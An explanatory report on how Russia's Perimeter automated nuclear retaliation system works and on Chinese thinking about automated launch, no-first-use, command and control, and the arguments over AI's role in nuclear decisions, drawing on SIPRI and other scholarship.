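# Chinese commentary on automated nuclear retaliation systems such as Russia's Perimeter

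## How Perimeter works and what automatic retaliation means

Perimeter is a nuclear command system that the Soviet Union developed in the 1970s and 1980s and that Russia inherited. It is meant to get a launch order to the country's surviving missiles after an attack has killed the leaders who would normally give one. Western writers often call it Dead Hand, and popular accounts tend to describe a machine that would fire the whole arsenal with nobody left alive to decide. Chinese officers, scholars, journalists and officials have written about Perimeter and about the counterpart using artificial intelligence (AI) that American authors proposed for the United States in 2019. The subject matters to China because its government has pledged since 1964 never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, a policy known as no first use. Its deterrent therefore depends on a person or a system being able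 to order retaliation after an enemy has struck.

Readers need to know what Perimeter does to judge which parts of it Chinese authors accept or reject, and the popular account is probably wrong about the most important part.

### Basic terms

A second strike is a country's nuclear counterattack after an enemy's nuclear attack. Deterrence depends heavily on the threat of one, because an attacker who expects it gains nothing by striking first. Specialists call a situation strategically stable when no nuclear power gains by striking first or by racing to build more weapons.

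Missiles that survive in their silos are useless if no order reaches them, so an enemy might target the leaders as well as the weapons. A decapitation strike is an attack meant to kill or cut off the leaders who could order retaliation. It is directed at nuclear command and control, which is the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state orders or forbids the use of nuclear weapons.

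Governments can guard against decapitation in several ways. They can plan to launch on warning, firing after satellites or radars detect incoming missiles but before the warheads land. They can pre-delegate, authorizing lower commanders in advance to launch if they cannot reach the leaders. Or they can automate part of the retaliation process.

Automatic retaliation is a nuclear launch that a machine triggers, with no human decision after the attack begins. It is still automatic if somebody switched the machine on beforehand, as long as nobody has to do anything once the warheads start landing. In semi-automatic retaliation, machines check preset conditions and pass orders along, but a person must still act before the missiles launch. That act may be as small as a junior officer pressing a button, and most of the argument over Perimeter is about whether it exists and whether it amounts to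 a decision.

### Why the Soviet Union built it

For most of the 1960s, Soviet planners assumed that a crisis would leave them time to ready the missiles, send the orders and, if necessary, delegate launch authority. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) dates the shift away from this assumption to the second half of the decade, when rival missile design bureaus argued over what strategy the next generation of missiles should serve, a dispute known at the time as the "small civil war". A high-level commission settled it by recommending a "deep second strike", in which the country would ride out an attack and then retaliate. The commission considered and rejected launch on warning. American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos, and radars on Soviet territory would have detected the warheads too late to leave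 much time for a decision.

Riding out an attack made command and control much harder, because orders now had to get through while nuclear weapons were exploding. The designers also set themselves the requirement that an unauthorised launch be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision between the Earth and a large asteroid.

Petr Topychkanov, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces who contributed a chapter to Boulanin (2019), *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, ties Perimeter to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The treaty allowed each superpower to defend only one region against missiles, and the Soviet Union chose Moscow. Because it could not shield the rest of the country, the government focused on being able to retaliate, and in 1974 it ordered research and development on Perimeter.

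The fear of decapitation grew over the following decade. The journalist David Hoffman, in *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, writes that Soviet leaders from Brezhnev onwards feared American missiles could kill them within minutes. The Pershing II, a fast American missile based in Western Europe, fitted this fear best. Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, a student essay that draws largely on Hoffman's book, gives its flight time to Moscow as six minutes. President Reagan's plan for a missile shield added to the fear. John Borrie, a disarmament researcher, writes in Boulanin's volume that Soviet officials imagined an American first strike destroying their command network and most of their missiles, and the shield stopping the few that were left.

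The leaders were another weak point. At a command exercise in 1972, according to a Soviet general who was in the room, Leonid Brezhnev "trembled" when officers asked him to push a button, and he wanted the defence minister's assurance that it was only an exercise. The story comes from interviews with Soviet officials in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009), published for the US National Security Archive. Beudot also cites the failing health of Brezhnev's successors as a reason for wanting a system that did not depend on one sick man.

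Engineers tested Perimeter in 1984 and, by most accounts, it entered service in 1985. The Russian defence ministry's website gives 1986, according to *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019).

### From crisis to launch

Neither the Soviet nor the Russian government has published a technical description of Perimeter. Outsiders' knowledge comes from a few former insiders, chiefly Valery Yarynich, an officer of the Strategic Rocket Forces who later served on the General Staff, and from scholars who have combined his testimony with other fragmentary evidence. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in the 2001 handbook that Podvig edited, includes a note that almost no information exists about Russian command and control. The sequence below is therefore a reconstruction, though its main parts recur across sources.

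In peacetime, Russia's missile forces are physically unable to carry out a launch order. The leadership must first send a preliminary command, which connects the channels the order would travel through. Podvig thinks the head of state, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff would have to agree on this command in a conference call, then use the portable terminals known as nuclear briefcases. The command does not launch any missiles, so the threshold for giving it is not especially high, and leaders could give it in a crisis before receiving any warning of an attack. At about the same time, the supreme commander can pre-delegate launch authority to a reserve command post, allowing it to order retaliation with its own codes if certain conditions are met.

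Perimeter depends on evidence that warheads have already exploded on home soil, while early-warning satellites and radars look for incoming missiles. Perimeter's sensors register ground shaking, light, radiation and air pressure. Podvig describes similar caution in the ordinary Soviet procedure. After the preliminary command, the General Staff would wait for confirmation of the attack, typically the detection of nuclear explosions in the country, before the leaders gave any launch order.

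Besides explosions, the equipment must detect a loss of communication with the supreme commander. Podvig adds a further condition, the loss of the General Staff's central command post. Nicholas Thompson, who wrote about Perimeter for Wired magazine, said in a radio interview with KPBS (2009) that if the line to the defence leadership still works, the system shuts itself off because people are alive to decide.

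If the line is dead, authority passes to the crew of a protected bunker. Beudot, following Hoffman, describes three duty officers in a buried sphere who check that the leadership has given advance permission, that there are signs of nuclear explosions, and that contact with the leadership is lost. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* reprints a passage from Wired in which the person on duty might be a minister sent there during the crisis or a 25-year-old junior officer. Podvig writes that it is unknown how much freedom that person would have.

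When the crew acts, it launches command rockets, which Ryabikhin identifies as modified UR-100 intercontinental missiles. For 20 to 50 minutes, their powerful radio transmitters broadcast the launch order and authorising codes over the missile fields, bypassing every intermediate headquarters. Missiles in silos can then take off without any action by their own crews, who may be dead. Submarines and bombers can probably also receive the order, directly or through relay stations. All accounts describe this last stage as automatic, but they differ on the stage before it.

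Topychkanov gives a different sequence for that earlier stage. In his account, either people or sensor data can put Perimeter on alert. The system then sends a yes-or-no request to the General Staff, then to the nuclear briefcase, and then to any command centre of the Strategic Rocket Forces. If none of them answers, retaliation begins. He stresses that authorised commanders can see every change of status and cancel it, but in this version the launch does not require any crew's consent.

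### Crew or machine

The designers considered a fully automatic system. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the original plan was for the supreme commander to activate Perimeter at the first signs of an attack. If no order to stop reached its command station within a certain time, the command rockets would launch by themselves. The system would therefore retaliate if the leaders had been killed, but surviving leaders could still call it off if they learned that the warning was false.

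Good evidence suggests that the Soviet command refused to adopt an automatic trigger. Viktor Surikov, who had been deputy director of a leading Soviet missile research institute, told the American interviewer John Hines in September 1993 that he and his subordinates had designed one. It used seismic, light and radiation sensors and would launch the command rockets if the leaders were dead or unable to communicate. His institute's director and the Communist Party secretary in charge of military industry approved the concept. But Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, who became Chief of the General Staff in September 1984, rejected it on the advice of a trusted general, Varfolomei Korobushin. The trigger "was never realized", according to the interview summary in Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*. Hines wrote that summary from notes, so the wording is his. Still, Surikov's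 account is more credible because he was reporting the rejection of his own team's design.

Colonel General Andrian Danilevich also said, in interviews that Burr and Savranskaya published, that the Soviets explored automatic systems, found them too dangerous and unreliable, and stopped developing them. Podvig's documents describe a 1980s proposal to switch on an automatic mode during a "threatening period" and notify the adversary, presumably so that nobody in Washington would think decapitation could succeed. They also show that the idea lacked support among the leaders and that the command system never operated in that mode.

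Several other interviewees in the same collection disagreed, saying that the automatic trigger was deployed but would be activated only in a crisis. Vitalii Kataev was in a position to know, as a senior adviser in the party's defence industry department. According to a summary of his interview by the blogger Rijmenants (2010), Dead Hand was one of two ways to launch the command rockets. Burr and Savranskaya treated the question as open.

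The two bodies of testimony may conflict less than they seem to. The dissenting witnesses remember a trigger for use only in a crisis, which is almost exactly the proposal that failed, according to Podvig's documents. An official could easily misremember a plan as a deployment, or describe the sensors and the crew's checklist as an automatic trigger. Inconsistent terms add to the confusion. Borrie uses Perimeter for the command rockets alone and Dead Hand for the wider arrangement that decides when to fire them, while Topychkanov avoids the name Dead Hand because he finds no support for it in Russian-language sources. A writer who calls Perimeter automatic may mean only that the rockets pass on the order without human help, which is true.

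Most of the evidence from the Soviet period supports a semi-automatic system with a crew. There are no comparable documents for Russia today. Dmitry Stefanovich, a researcher at a Moscow institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences, writes that a human always remains part of the chain, but that full automation is technically feasible and could return to the agenda if strategic stability deteriorated quickly.

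Even if the crew exists, its members may not decide anything. Borrie quotes a passage from Hoffman's book that calls the duty officers "just another cog" in a regimented system. On this view, officers who had been drilled on the checklist would naturally follow it once the highest authorities had given permission and every condition was met. Yarynich, who had worked on the system, saw the officers as a last chance to say no, and doubted that all of them would press the button when half the world was already gone. Neither view has been tested. The problem is not limited to Perimeter, since Bruce Blair, a former US Air Force officer, made a similar point about American launch crews, who also sit in bunkers with preset instructions.

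### The case for and the case against

The main argument for Perimeter is that it lets leaders wait when they receive a warning of attack. A warning system can give a false alarm, which reports an attack that is not happening, or produce a missed attack, which is a failure to detect a real one. A leader who receives a warning has only a few minutes to judge it. Launching on a false alarm would start a real war, but if the warning is true, waiting may leave nobody to order retaliation. A leader who trusts that retaliation will happen anyway loses much less by waiting, and so has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning.

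Two Russian insiders, Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, told Wired that the system was meant to restrain the Soviet side's own leaders. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* reproduces the passage in which Zheleznyakov says the point was "to cool down all these hotheads". Borrie accepts, at least as an account of what Soviet officials believed, that guaranteed retaliation allowed them to switch the system on and wait.

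It is unclear whether Perimeter had that effect. Topychkanov writes that launch on warning remained the main principle of the Soviet nuclear posture until the end of the Cold War, which would mean that the doctrine of firing early did not change after Perimeter went on duty. On Podvig's reading, the Soviet Union never relied on launch on warning, and Perimeter supported an existing habit of waiting. He also notes that in the early 1980s, as Perimeter was nearing service, Soviet forces were moving towards retaliating faster, before an attack had ended. Neither account shows that Perimeter made anyone more willing to wait, and the claim that it did rests on what its builders said they intended.

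The argument also does not require full automation. A leader can wait if someone will be able to act afterwards, and a crew in a bunker can do that. Removing the crew adds only the certainty that no officer will refuse. The case for full automation therefore depends on thinking that a refusal by the crew is a bigger danger than a mistake by the machine. Akhromeev, who turned down the automatic trigger, evidently did not think so.

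Another argument for automatic retaliation is that it deters the enemy from a decapitation strike. A rational attacker will not try one if retaliation is certain, but the attacker has to know that it is. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret from the United States, and so gave up whatever deterrent effect it might have had, much like the Soviet leaders in Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, who build a doomsday machine and put off announcing it.

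The objection to automatic retaliation is that a machine may be wrong and its missiles cannot be recalled. According to the 2001 handbook, the Soviets rejected the automatic plan because the countdown might prove impossible to stop once it had started. The plan's safety device was a stop order, which depended on communications. Those can fail for many reasons besides the death of the leadership, and the failure would look the same from inside a bunker.

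A fixed rule also removes the room for judgement that the Soviet procedure allowed. Podvig notes that the leaders could choose not to respond, and that they might not have retaliated against a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion, because they would presumably have thought it was an accident. A program that retaliates when it detects an explosion and a loss of communications could not make that exception unless its designers had foreseen the case. Warning systems on both sides did give false alarms, including the well-known ones of 1980 and 1983, and people recognised the mistakes.

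Topychkanov answers part of this. He finds it difficult to imagine a false alert when no nuclear attack has happened, because Perimeter needs evidence of actual nuclear explosions. That distinguishes it from a system that would fire on satellite data. The requirement is less helpful in the cases that are hardest to judge, such as an accidental detonation, a limited strike, or an explosion during a war that has already cut communications.

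Borrie's objection is more general. He pictures a command system as a dumb-bell, with detection at one end, the launching of weapons at the other, and human assessment as the bar between. Both ends became highly automated during the Cold War. If assessment is automated too, an error in detection can lead directly to a launch, so he thinks it matters most to keep the two ends apart. The Americans seem to have reasoned similarly. They had command rockets, the Emergency Rocket Communications System, but Borrie reports that they never connected them to anything like Dead Hand, for fear of an accident.

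In another chapter of the same volume, Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, argues that governments may weigh this differently depending on how far they trust their second strike. The more vulnerable a state thinks its retaliatory forces are, the more it stands to gain from removing people from the process, because it fears decapitation. By that reasoning, the weaker nuclear powers would be the most tempted.

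### What Russia says about it now

The evidence that Perimeter existed and had command rockets is about as strong as any in this field. Information about its present condition comes only from Russian statements that no outsider has been able to check.

Accounts of whether Perimeter stayed in service differ. Topychkanov, relying on a Russian press article, writes that Russia froze the system in 1995 as it took nuclear forces off alert, and that parts of it then became outdated. Yarynich told Wired in 2009 that it was being upgraded continuously. In December 2011 Sergei Karakayev, the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told a Moscow newspaper that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. Topychkanov interprets this as a revival, whereas Ryabikhin, describing the same interview, reports Karakayev as saying that the system "continues" on duty. Karakayev's statement is the firmest available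 because he commanded the force concerned, but he was also speaking for a government that benefits if others believe him.

Viktor Yesin, a retired colonel general and former chief of staff of the same force, said in November 2018 that Perimeter was working and had been improved. But he warned that it would lose its effect if the United States left the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles and put such missiles in Europe, because a first strike might then leave Russia too few weapons to retaliate with. Perimeter sends launch orders, so its value depends on missiles surviving to receive them. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

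Politicians' remarks are weaker evidence. Topychkanov reads Vladimir Putin's statement in October 2018 that any aggressor should know retaliation was inevitable as a sign of Perimeter's role, but the words he quotes do not name the system. In November 2020 Putin told officials to keep upgrading nuclear command and control, and The Moscow Times (2020) mentioned Perimeter in its article, citing unspecified "reports". Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, did name Dead Hand in a threat to the United States in 2025, but his threat is not evidence of whether the system works.

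Later writers, in China and elsewhere, connect Perimeter with AI. Ryabikhin repeats a report that AI software is at the centre of the system, but labels it unconfirmed. He says that Perimeter's characteristics and capabilities are unknown, and that most of what circulates about it is rumour, much of it from the Western press. The Soviet original, as Borrie describes it, was far from AI. It ran on simple if-then conditions, and he compares it to an automated telephone exchange.

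Changes in Russian doctrine are only indirect evidence of how Perimeter works now. The 2020 and 2024 versions both allow nuclear use on reliable data that an attack has been launched. This suggests launch on warning, which Perimeter's defenders say the system makes unnecessary. Podvig suspects that the wording may be there partly to keep an attacker guessing. He thinks the conditions that led Soviet planners to prefer waiting have not changed, and infers that the basic procedure is probably still the same. If he is right, a person still has to act before the command rockets fly.

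## How China prepared to strike back without automation, 1964 to 2016

As far as outside scholars have been able to establish, China's leaders up to 2016 accepted a real risk of being unable to retaliate, and put more effort into making sure that nobody could launch without them. Horowitz argues that vulnerable states have the most to gain from automating retaliation. By that argument China was an obvious candidate, because it kept a small missile force for decades after its first nuclear test in 1964 and had two much stronger nuclear powers as potential enemies.

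### A small force that could strike late

China has barely changed its declared nuclear policy since 1964. Lewis and Xue (2012), in *Making China's nuclear war plan*, connect the no-first-use pledge to *hou fa zhi ren*, a principle of Chinese military strategy that means gaining the upper hand by striking only after the enemy has struck. They also attribute the pledge to China having too few missiles to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, which would have made striking first close to suicide.

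The founders of China's nuclear programme wanted only what Marshal Nie Rongzhen called the "minimum retaliation means", and gave the military almost no further guidance. For more than twenty years China had nuclear weapons but no explicit nuclear strategy. In the mid-1980s the Second Artillery, the branch of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) that ran the missiles, asked Major General Li Lijing to oversee the writing of its operational doctrine. He reported that there was no national strategy to base it on. Some 50 to 60 experts met in Beijing during 1987 to draft one, and the leadership took another two years to approve it, under the new term "limited nuclear retaliation".

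Chinese military analysts now say that China practised "existential" deterrence under Mao Zedong, meaning that the mere existence of its small nuclear force made enemies hesitate. This kind of deterrence only requires an attacker to doubt that it can destroy every missile, so the defender does not have to make retaliation certain. If the analysts are right, China had much less need of a system like Perimeter, whose deterrent value depends on certain retaliation.

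Lewis and Xue think the 1969 border conflict with the Soviet Union confirmed the theory, because China's few weapons kept Moscow from attacking Chinese nuclear sites. That is doubtful. The Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang has pointed out that the DF-2, the missile China had at the time, could not reach a Soviet city.

Chinese leaders also valued the weapons for political reasons. Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, quotes Deng Xiaoping saying in 1988 that without its bombs and satellites China would not have counted as a major power. Weapons can confer status without being ready to fire quickly, which may help explain why the leaders tolerated a slow system for so long.

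The most detailed public reconstruction of that system is Fiona Cunningham's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China* (2019), which draws on PLA textbooks, military newspapers and histories written by officers. She describes a force that planned to absorb a nuclear attack before retaliating. It increasingly moved its missiles by road to make them harder to hit, but until recently it could launch them only from sites that engineers had surveyed beforehand. Crews trained to live and operate their equipment in underground shelters for long periods, with rationed food and water.

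In peacetime the missiles had no warheads on them. The Second Artillery kept the warheads in a central depot tunnelled into a mountain in Shaanxi province, far from many of the launch units. It could release them only if the top leadership ordered a higher alert level. At the first of the three levels, warheads and missiles stayed apart; at the second, units prepared to carry out a launch order; and at the third, they were ready to carry one out.

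An enemy that attacked without warning would therefore have caught the force at its least ready. The survivors would have had to bring warheads out of the mountain, fit them to missiles and wait for an order, all after nuclear explosions on Chinese territory. This would have been slow, but the no-first-use policy did not require a fast reply. China could retaliate late as long as some missiles and warheads survived and an order could reach them.

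China could hardly have launched on warning. Cunningham counts three large ground-based radars and no early-warning satellites, so its leaders would have had little time to react. The Soviet commission of the 1960s had rejected launch on warning partly for the same reason. By 2013 some PLA publications had begun to discuss launching before enemy warheads land, but China was still years from having the equipment to do it.

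China has since expanded its small arsenal. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* that it has about 600 warheads, and Zhao writes that many Chinese nuclear experts did not expect the build-up.

### Control first, survival second

Negative control means preventing any launch that the leaders have not ordered, and positive control means making sure that a launch happens when they do order it. The two can conflict, since a lock on a warhead that stops a rogue officer also stops a loyal one who has lost the code. Cunningham's main finding is that Chinese leaders favored negative control when they had to choose, even if it made the force less likely to survive.

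By 1967, the Central Military Commission, China's highest military decision-making body, had taken direct command of the missile force. Other branches of the PLA received their orders through regional commands, but the missile force's orders went from the Commission to Second Artillery headquarters, then to a missile base, then to a launch battalion.

Her strongest evidence is the separate storage of warheads. She argues that China probably has technical locks on its weapons by now, and that once it had them it no longer needed to keep the warheads apart to prevent an unauthorised launch. It kept them apart anyway, although this made the force easier to disarm. However, she is inferring that the locks exist. Chinese weapons scientists asked the United States for help with them in the 1990s and did not get it, and Kania (2019), in *Emerging Technologies, Emerging Challenges*, finds no definitive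 evidence that China uses them. If China had no reliable locks, separate storage was a necessity and is weaker evidence of what its leaders preferred. Even so, they accepted a slower and more vulnerable force to keep control of it.

China worked hard on getting orders through. After 1973, the Central Military Commission and the PLA's General Staff Department decided that the Second Artillery would develop an "automated command system". This was a computer network for sending commanders' orders to their units, not an automated retaliation system like Perimeter. The engineers' early problems were unreliable computers and the difficulty of typing Chinese characters into them. During a missile test in October 1985, a microcomputer that could handle Chinese text passed the commander's spoken instructions to the units carrying them out. By about 1998, every unit was on the network, and commanders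 in Beijing could watch launch preparations by live video, consult maps, weather data and intelligence, and send orders.

"Automated" here means that computers carry and display information. One PLA reference work on the missile force uses "military command automation system" as another name for a command, control, communications and intelligence system, and lists personnel among its parts. Kania likewise treats 指挥自动化 (command automation) as roughly equivalent to the American term for such networks. Neither account suggests that the network could order a launch without a human decision.

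The network's most important feature for retaliation is that it can skip levels of command. Orders would normally pass from headquarters to base to brigade and so on, but if an attack had destroyed a missile base, headquarters could send the order straight to the brigade, the battalion or even the launch company. The PLA also set up reserve and rear command posts, which it staffed only at the two higher alert levels. It could communicate by radio, cable, fibre-optic line and satellite. If all of these failed, liaison officers were to carry the order to the unit in person, according to a 2004 textbook for missile officers.

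Perimeter's command rockets also bypass intermediate headquarters, but they can launch missiles without any action by the missile crews, whereas the Chinese order goes to a launch unit whose members must act on it. Sending a courier over damaged roads is a very different kind of backup from Perimeter, and it makes sense only for a country willing to retaliate days later.

China also built some of the sensors that an automatic system would need. In 1974 it began work on a network to detect nuclear explosions, and during the 1980s it linked the network's reporting centres to the Central Military Commission. The PLA's official glossary lists seismic waves, electromagnetic pulses and radiation among the means of detection, much like the signals that Perimeter monitors. Because China promises to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation, it needs to know when it has been attacked. Cunningham describes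 the network as reporting to commanders and describes no link between it and the missiles.

### If the leaders were killed

Skipping levels helps when an attack destroys the middle of the chain of command, but not if the people at the top die before giving an order. Perimeter was built for this problem. How China would have dealt with it is not publicly known.

Analysts disagree about who must give the order. Cunningham writes that the leaders of the Central Military Commission and of the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the head of the Communist Party, must authorise both the alerting and the use of nuclear weapons. Kania thinks that in all likelihood only Xi Jinping could authorise a nuclear attack, as head of both the Party and the Commission. The difference matters after a decapitation strike, because surviving leaders might be able to exercise collective authority, whereas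 an enemy could remove one man's authority by killing him, unless somebody has a right to succeed him. The legal framework for China's nuclear command is not public, so outsiders cannot say whether anyone has that right.

China's one known nuclear alert gives a hint about its early thinking. In October 1969, after Soviet nuclear threats, Marshal Lin Biao, Mao's chosen successor, put the whole PLA on alert and dispersed the country's leaders. Dispersal is the simplest protection against decapitation, but it requires some warning. Reserve command posts also need warning, because nobody staffs them in peacetime.

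Pre-delegating launch authority would let China retaliate after a surprise attack, but Cunningham finds no evidence that Chinese leaders have ever authorised it, and Kania considers it relatively unlikely. The lack of evidence is only a weak reason to think they never did, since a government might well keep such an instruction secret. The way China stored its warheads is a stronger reason. Brigade commanders did not hold warheads in peacetime, so authority to launch would have been useless to them unless China also changed its storage practices.

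An automatic trigger would also have had nothing to fire in peacetime, because the warheads were stored separately from the missiles. But at the third alert level the missiles have their warheads and the crews are ready, so a pre-delegated order or an automatic trigger could work. The Soviet Union also meant Perimeter for use in a crisis. Separate storage therefore rules out a permanent system, but not one that the leaders would switch on when war looked likely.

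The Party's control of the weapons weighs against pre-delegation, which would give officers a decision that the leaders have kept from them since 1967. The Soviet and Russian militaries controlled much more of the launch process. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*, the Russian General Staff has direct access to the launch codes and can start a missile attack without the permission of political leaders. This is compatible with Podvig's account, in which political and military leaders would agree on the first command together, because he describes the intended procedure. In China, Party leaders kept even the warheads from the launch units until the leaders decided otherwise.

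A machine trigger is a less obvious case, because tight political control could be an argument for it. A Party that distrusts its officers might prefer a machine, which cannot disobey and would do what the leaders had decided in advance. But the leaders would have to trust the engineers who built the trigger and the officers who maintained it. They would also give up the choice not to retaliate, or to retaliate less, in circumstances they had not foreseen. Yarynich, a Perimeter veteran, counted giving up that choice as a benefit. "We remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military," he told Wired, in the article reprinted as History News Network's *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine*. Leaders who regard the decision to use nuclear weapons as theirs alone would see that as a reason to refuse.

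This is an inference from how China arranged its forces, since no Chinese leader of the period is publicly known to have considered a machine trigger and rejected it, as Akhromeev did in the Soviet Union. China may never have been in a position to make that choice. Its computers were poor when the Soviet Union was designing Perimeter, and the Second Artillery only became able to launch independently of the rest of the PLA in 1984, the year the Soviet system was tested.

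By the end of the period, Chinese strategists had more reason to want retaliation that did not depend on their leaders noticing an attack in time. Kania writes that they worried more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm, partly because they faced a stronger enemy and partly because they had less experience of false alarms than the Americans and Russians.

Submarines were the other source of pressure. No courier can reach a missile submarine at sea, and a submarine on patrol is of little use for deterrence unless it carries its warheads. Wu argues that the navy therefore cannot copy the missile force's practices. Crews need instructions in advance for losing contact with Beijing, and Cunningham adds that the leaders may have to consider pre-delegating launch authority to them. In 2019 it was still unclear whether the submarines would carry nuclear missiles in peacetime.

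### Chinese accounts of Perimeter before 2017

Chinese-language web searches turn up no account of Perimeter from 2016 or earlier. Search engines cover Chinese newspapers and military journals from those years poorly, so this is weak evidence that nobody wrote one. Without one, there is no early Chinese view of the system to compare with later ones, and no way to tell whether Chinese officers admired it or thought it reckless.

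Chinese specialists could certainly have known about Perimeter. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) described the system in the New York Times. It opened with American intelligence tracking two Soviet long-range missiles launched 40 minutes apart one day in November 1984. Lewis and Xue write that exchanges between Chinese and Western security specialists grew steadily in the 1990s. A Chinese reader who relied on Blair's article would have gotten the more frightening account, in which thousands of warheads could launch automatically once the top commanders were dead. The 2009 Wired article restored the bunker crew to the account.

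## Artificial intelligence and the American dead-hand proposal, 2017 to 2019

Between 2017 and 2019, Chinese specialists began to treat automated launch as a practical question. The Soviet Union had built Perimeter, which followed simple if-then rules, to solve a problem of its own. AI made the question more relevant to China because it might help the United States find the mobile missiles on which China's second strike depended. It might also take over judgements that until then only people could make.

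The Chinese government had already made AI a national priority in July 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a development plan that relied on "military-civilian fusion", the sharing of technology between the armed forces and civilian industry. In September 2018 a Beijing think tank, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, held a workshop on AI and nuclear risk with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). SIPRI published the resulting essays in October 2019 as the East Asian volume of Boulanin's series, edited by the American researcher Lora Saalman. Two months earlier, the American deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin had proposed that the United States consider a dead hand of its own.

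### The fear of missing an attack

Saalman's *Fear of False Negatives*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in April 2018, is the best-known source of evidence about Chinese attitudes in these years. She reviewed 904 Chinese-language articles, papers and books on AI and autonomous systems, some technical and some strategic. The writers worked at institutions such as the PLA's National Defence University, the Naval Aeronautical Engineering Institute and the China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology. Much of the material covered ordinary engineering tasks such as detecting equipment faults, simulating operations for training and processing data from remote sensors.

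Saalman concluded that American analysts mostly worried about false alarms, whereas Chinese analysts worried much more about missed attacks. The Chinese analysts feared a fast, stealthy and precise attack, such as one by a spaceplane or by Conventional Prompt Global Strike, an American effort to build non-nuclear weapons that could hit distant targets quickly. Kania described the same Chinese worry in 2019, and Saalman found it in Russia too.

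The finding is less precise than the number 904 suggests. In her summary of the study for the SIPRI volume, Saalman does not explain how she chose the writings or decided which error an author feared more, and she does not say how many of the writings expressed the fear. She did not compare them with a matching set of American writings. The Chinese source she cites for Chinese doubts about early warning is a 2012 journal article, which predates the AI boom. The contrast between the two countries is therefore one experienced reader's judgement of a large literature. This judgement is plausible, given how little early-warning equipment China had, but nobody could repeat the study from her description.

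She also reports that Chinese technical writings contain little or no discussion of keeping a human in the loop, which means requiring a person to approve what the machine does. Her example is a 2017 conference paper on data links for unmanned aircraft. This is less alarming than it sounds, because engineers writing about drones have little reason to discuss who orders a nuclear launch.

Later evidence is consistent with Saalman's finding about missed attacks. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* compares that finding with the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a PLA textbook. The textbook calls for a rapid response and for keeping land-based missiles on high alert, and it hardly mentions false alarms.

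A fear of missed attacks could, in principle, lead towards automatic launch. A lower threshold for raising the alarm catches more real attacks but also produces more false alarms, and a government that mainly fears missing an attack will accept a lower threshold. If it also expects very fast weapons, it will want to spend less time checking each alarm, and software can check faster than officers can. The government could still keep the final decision. But if it also decides to launch before the warheads land, it may have so little time left that letting the machine make the decision looks like a small change. Saalman warns only that the fear of missed attacks could lead China to automate more of its command and control, which could then produce a false alarm.

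Saalman does not discuss the possibility that a country expecting its radars to miss an attack could ignore them and build a trigger that, like Perimeter's sensors, responds to nuclear explosions on its own territory. Such a trigger would fit no first use better than launching on warning would, since the enemy would unmistakably have struck first.

Neither route is the obvious remedy, however. China had long planned to absorb an attack and retaliate later, so failing to detect an attack would prevent retaliation only if the attack destroyed too many missiles or the means of ordering their launch. More missiles, better hiding places and sturdier command posts would all reduce that danger without taking the launch decision away from anyone. Saalman also allows that China might worry less about a surprise first strike if better technology let it see more and made it sure that it could retaliate.

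### Machine launch in the SIPRI essays

In the SIPRI volume, Li Xiang, an assistant engineer at the China Shipbuilding Information Center, asks whether people or machines will decide whether to use nuclear weapons once AI enters nuclear command and control. He warns that a fully automated system might make accidental nuclear war more likely. His example is the Soviet system Dead Hand, which, he writes, would launch its missiles automatically if its seismic, light, radiation and pressure sensors detected a nuclear attack.

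Li cites Borrie's chapter in the European volume for this, but he leaves out the leaders' advance permission, the loss of contact with them and the bunker crew. His readers, like Blair's readers in 1993, would therefore think the system was fully automatic.

Li then turns to the false alarm of September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be wrong. Li calls this "just such an unexpected nuclear crisis". The incident is a strong argument for keeping people in charge of early warning, but a weak one against Perimeter, because the system was not yet in service and a satellite report alone could not have triggered it. The example counts against a system that launches on warning, and the system Li describes does not work that way.

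He concedes that human judgement is not always reliable, but argues that people should still have ultimate control because somebody must cope with uncertainties and take responsibility for using nuclear weapons. This conclusion does not depend on his description of Perimeter being correct, and the point about responsibility would hold even if a machine made fewer mistakes than people do. He supports his conclusion with a remark by General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, that the Pentagon should consider safeguards to ensure that humans, not machines, control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

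Li still takes the threat to China's second strike very seriously. He writes that China's deterrent relies on what Wu Riqiang calls "first-strike uncertainty", the attacker's doubt that it can destroy every missile. AI could remove that uncertainty by finding patterns in how the missiles move and where they launch from. As evidence, Li cites a 2017 experiment at the University of Missouri, where researchers trained an image-recognition program on 2,200 satellite pictures of air-defence missile sites. The program then located Chinese sites in 42 minutes, compared with about 60 hours for a person, and was right roughly 90 per cent of the time. These sites were fixed and the program had trouble with camouflage, so the experiment is weaker evidence about missiles that move and hide. If the United States did learn to track them, Li expects that China would have to put its nuclear forces on higher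 alert, and that both sides would then be more inclined to strike first.

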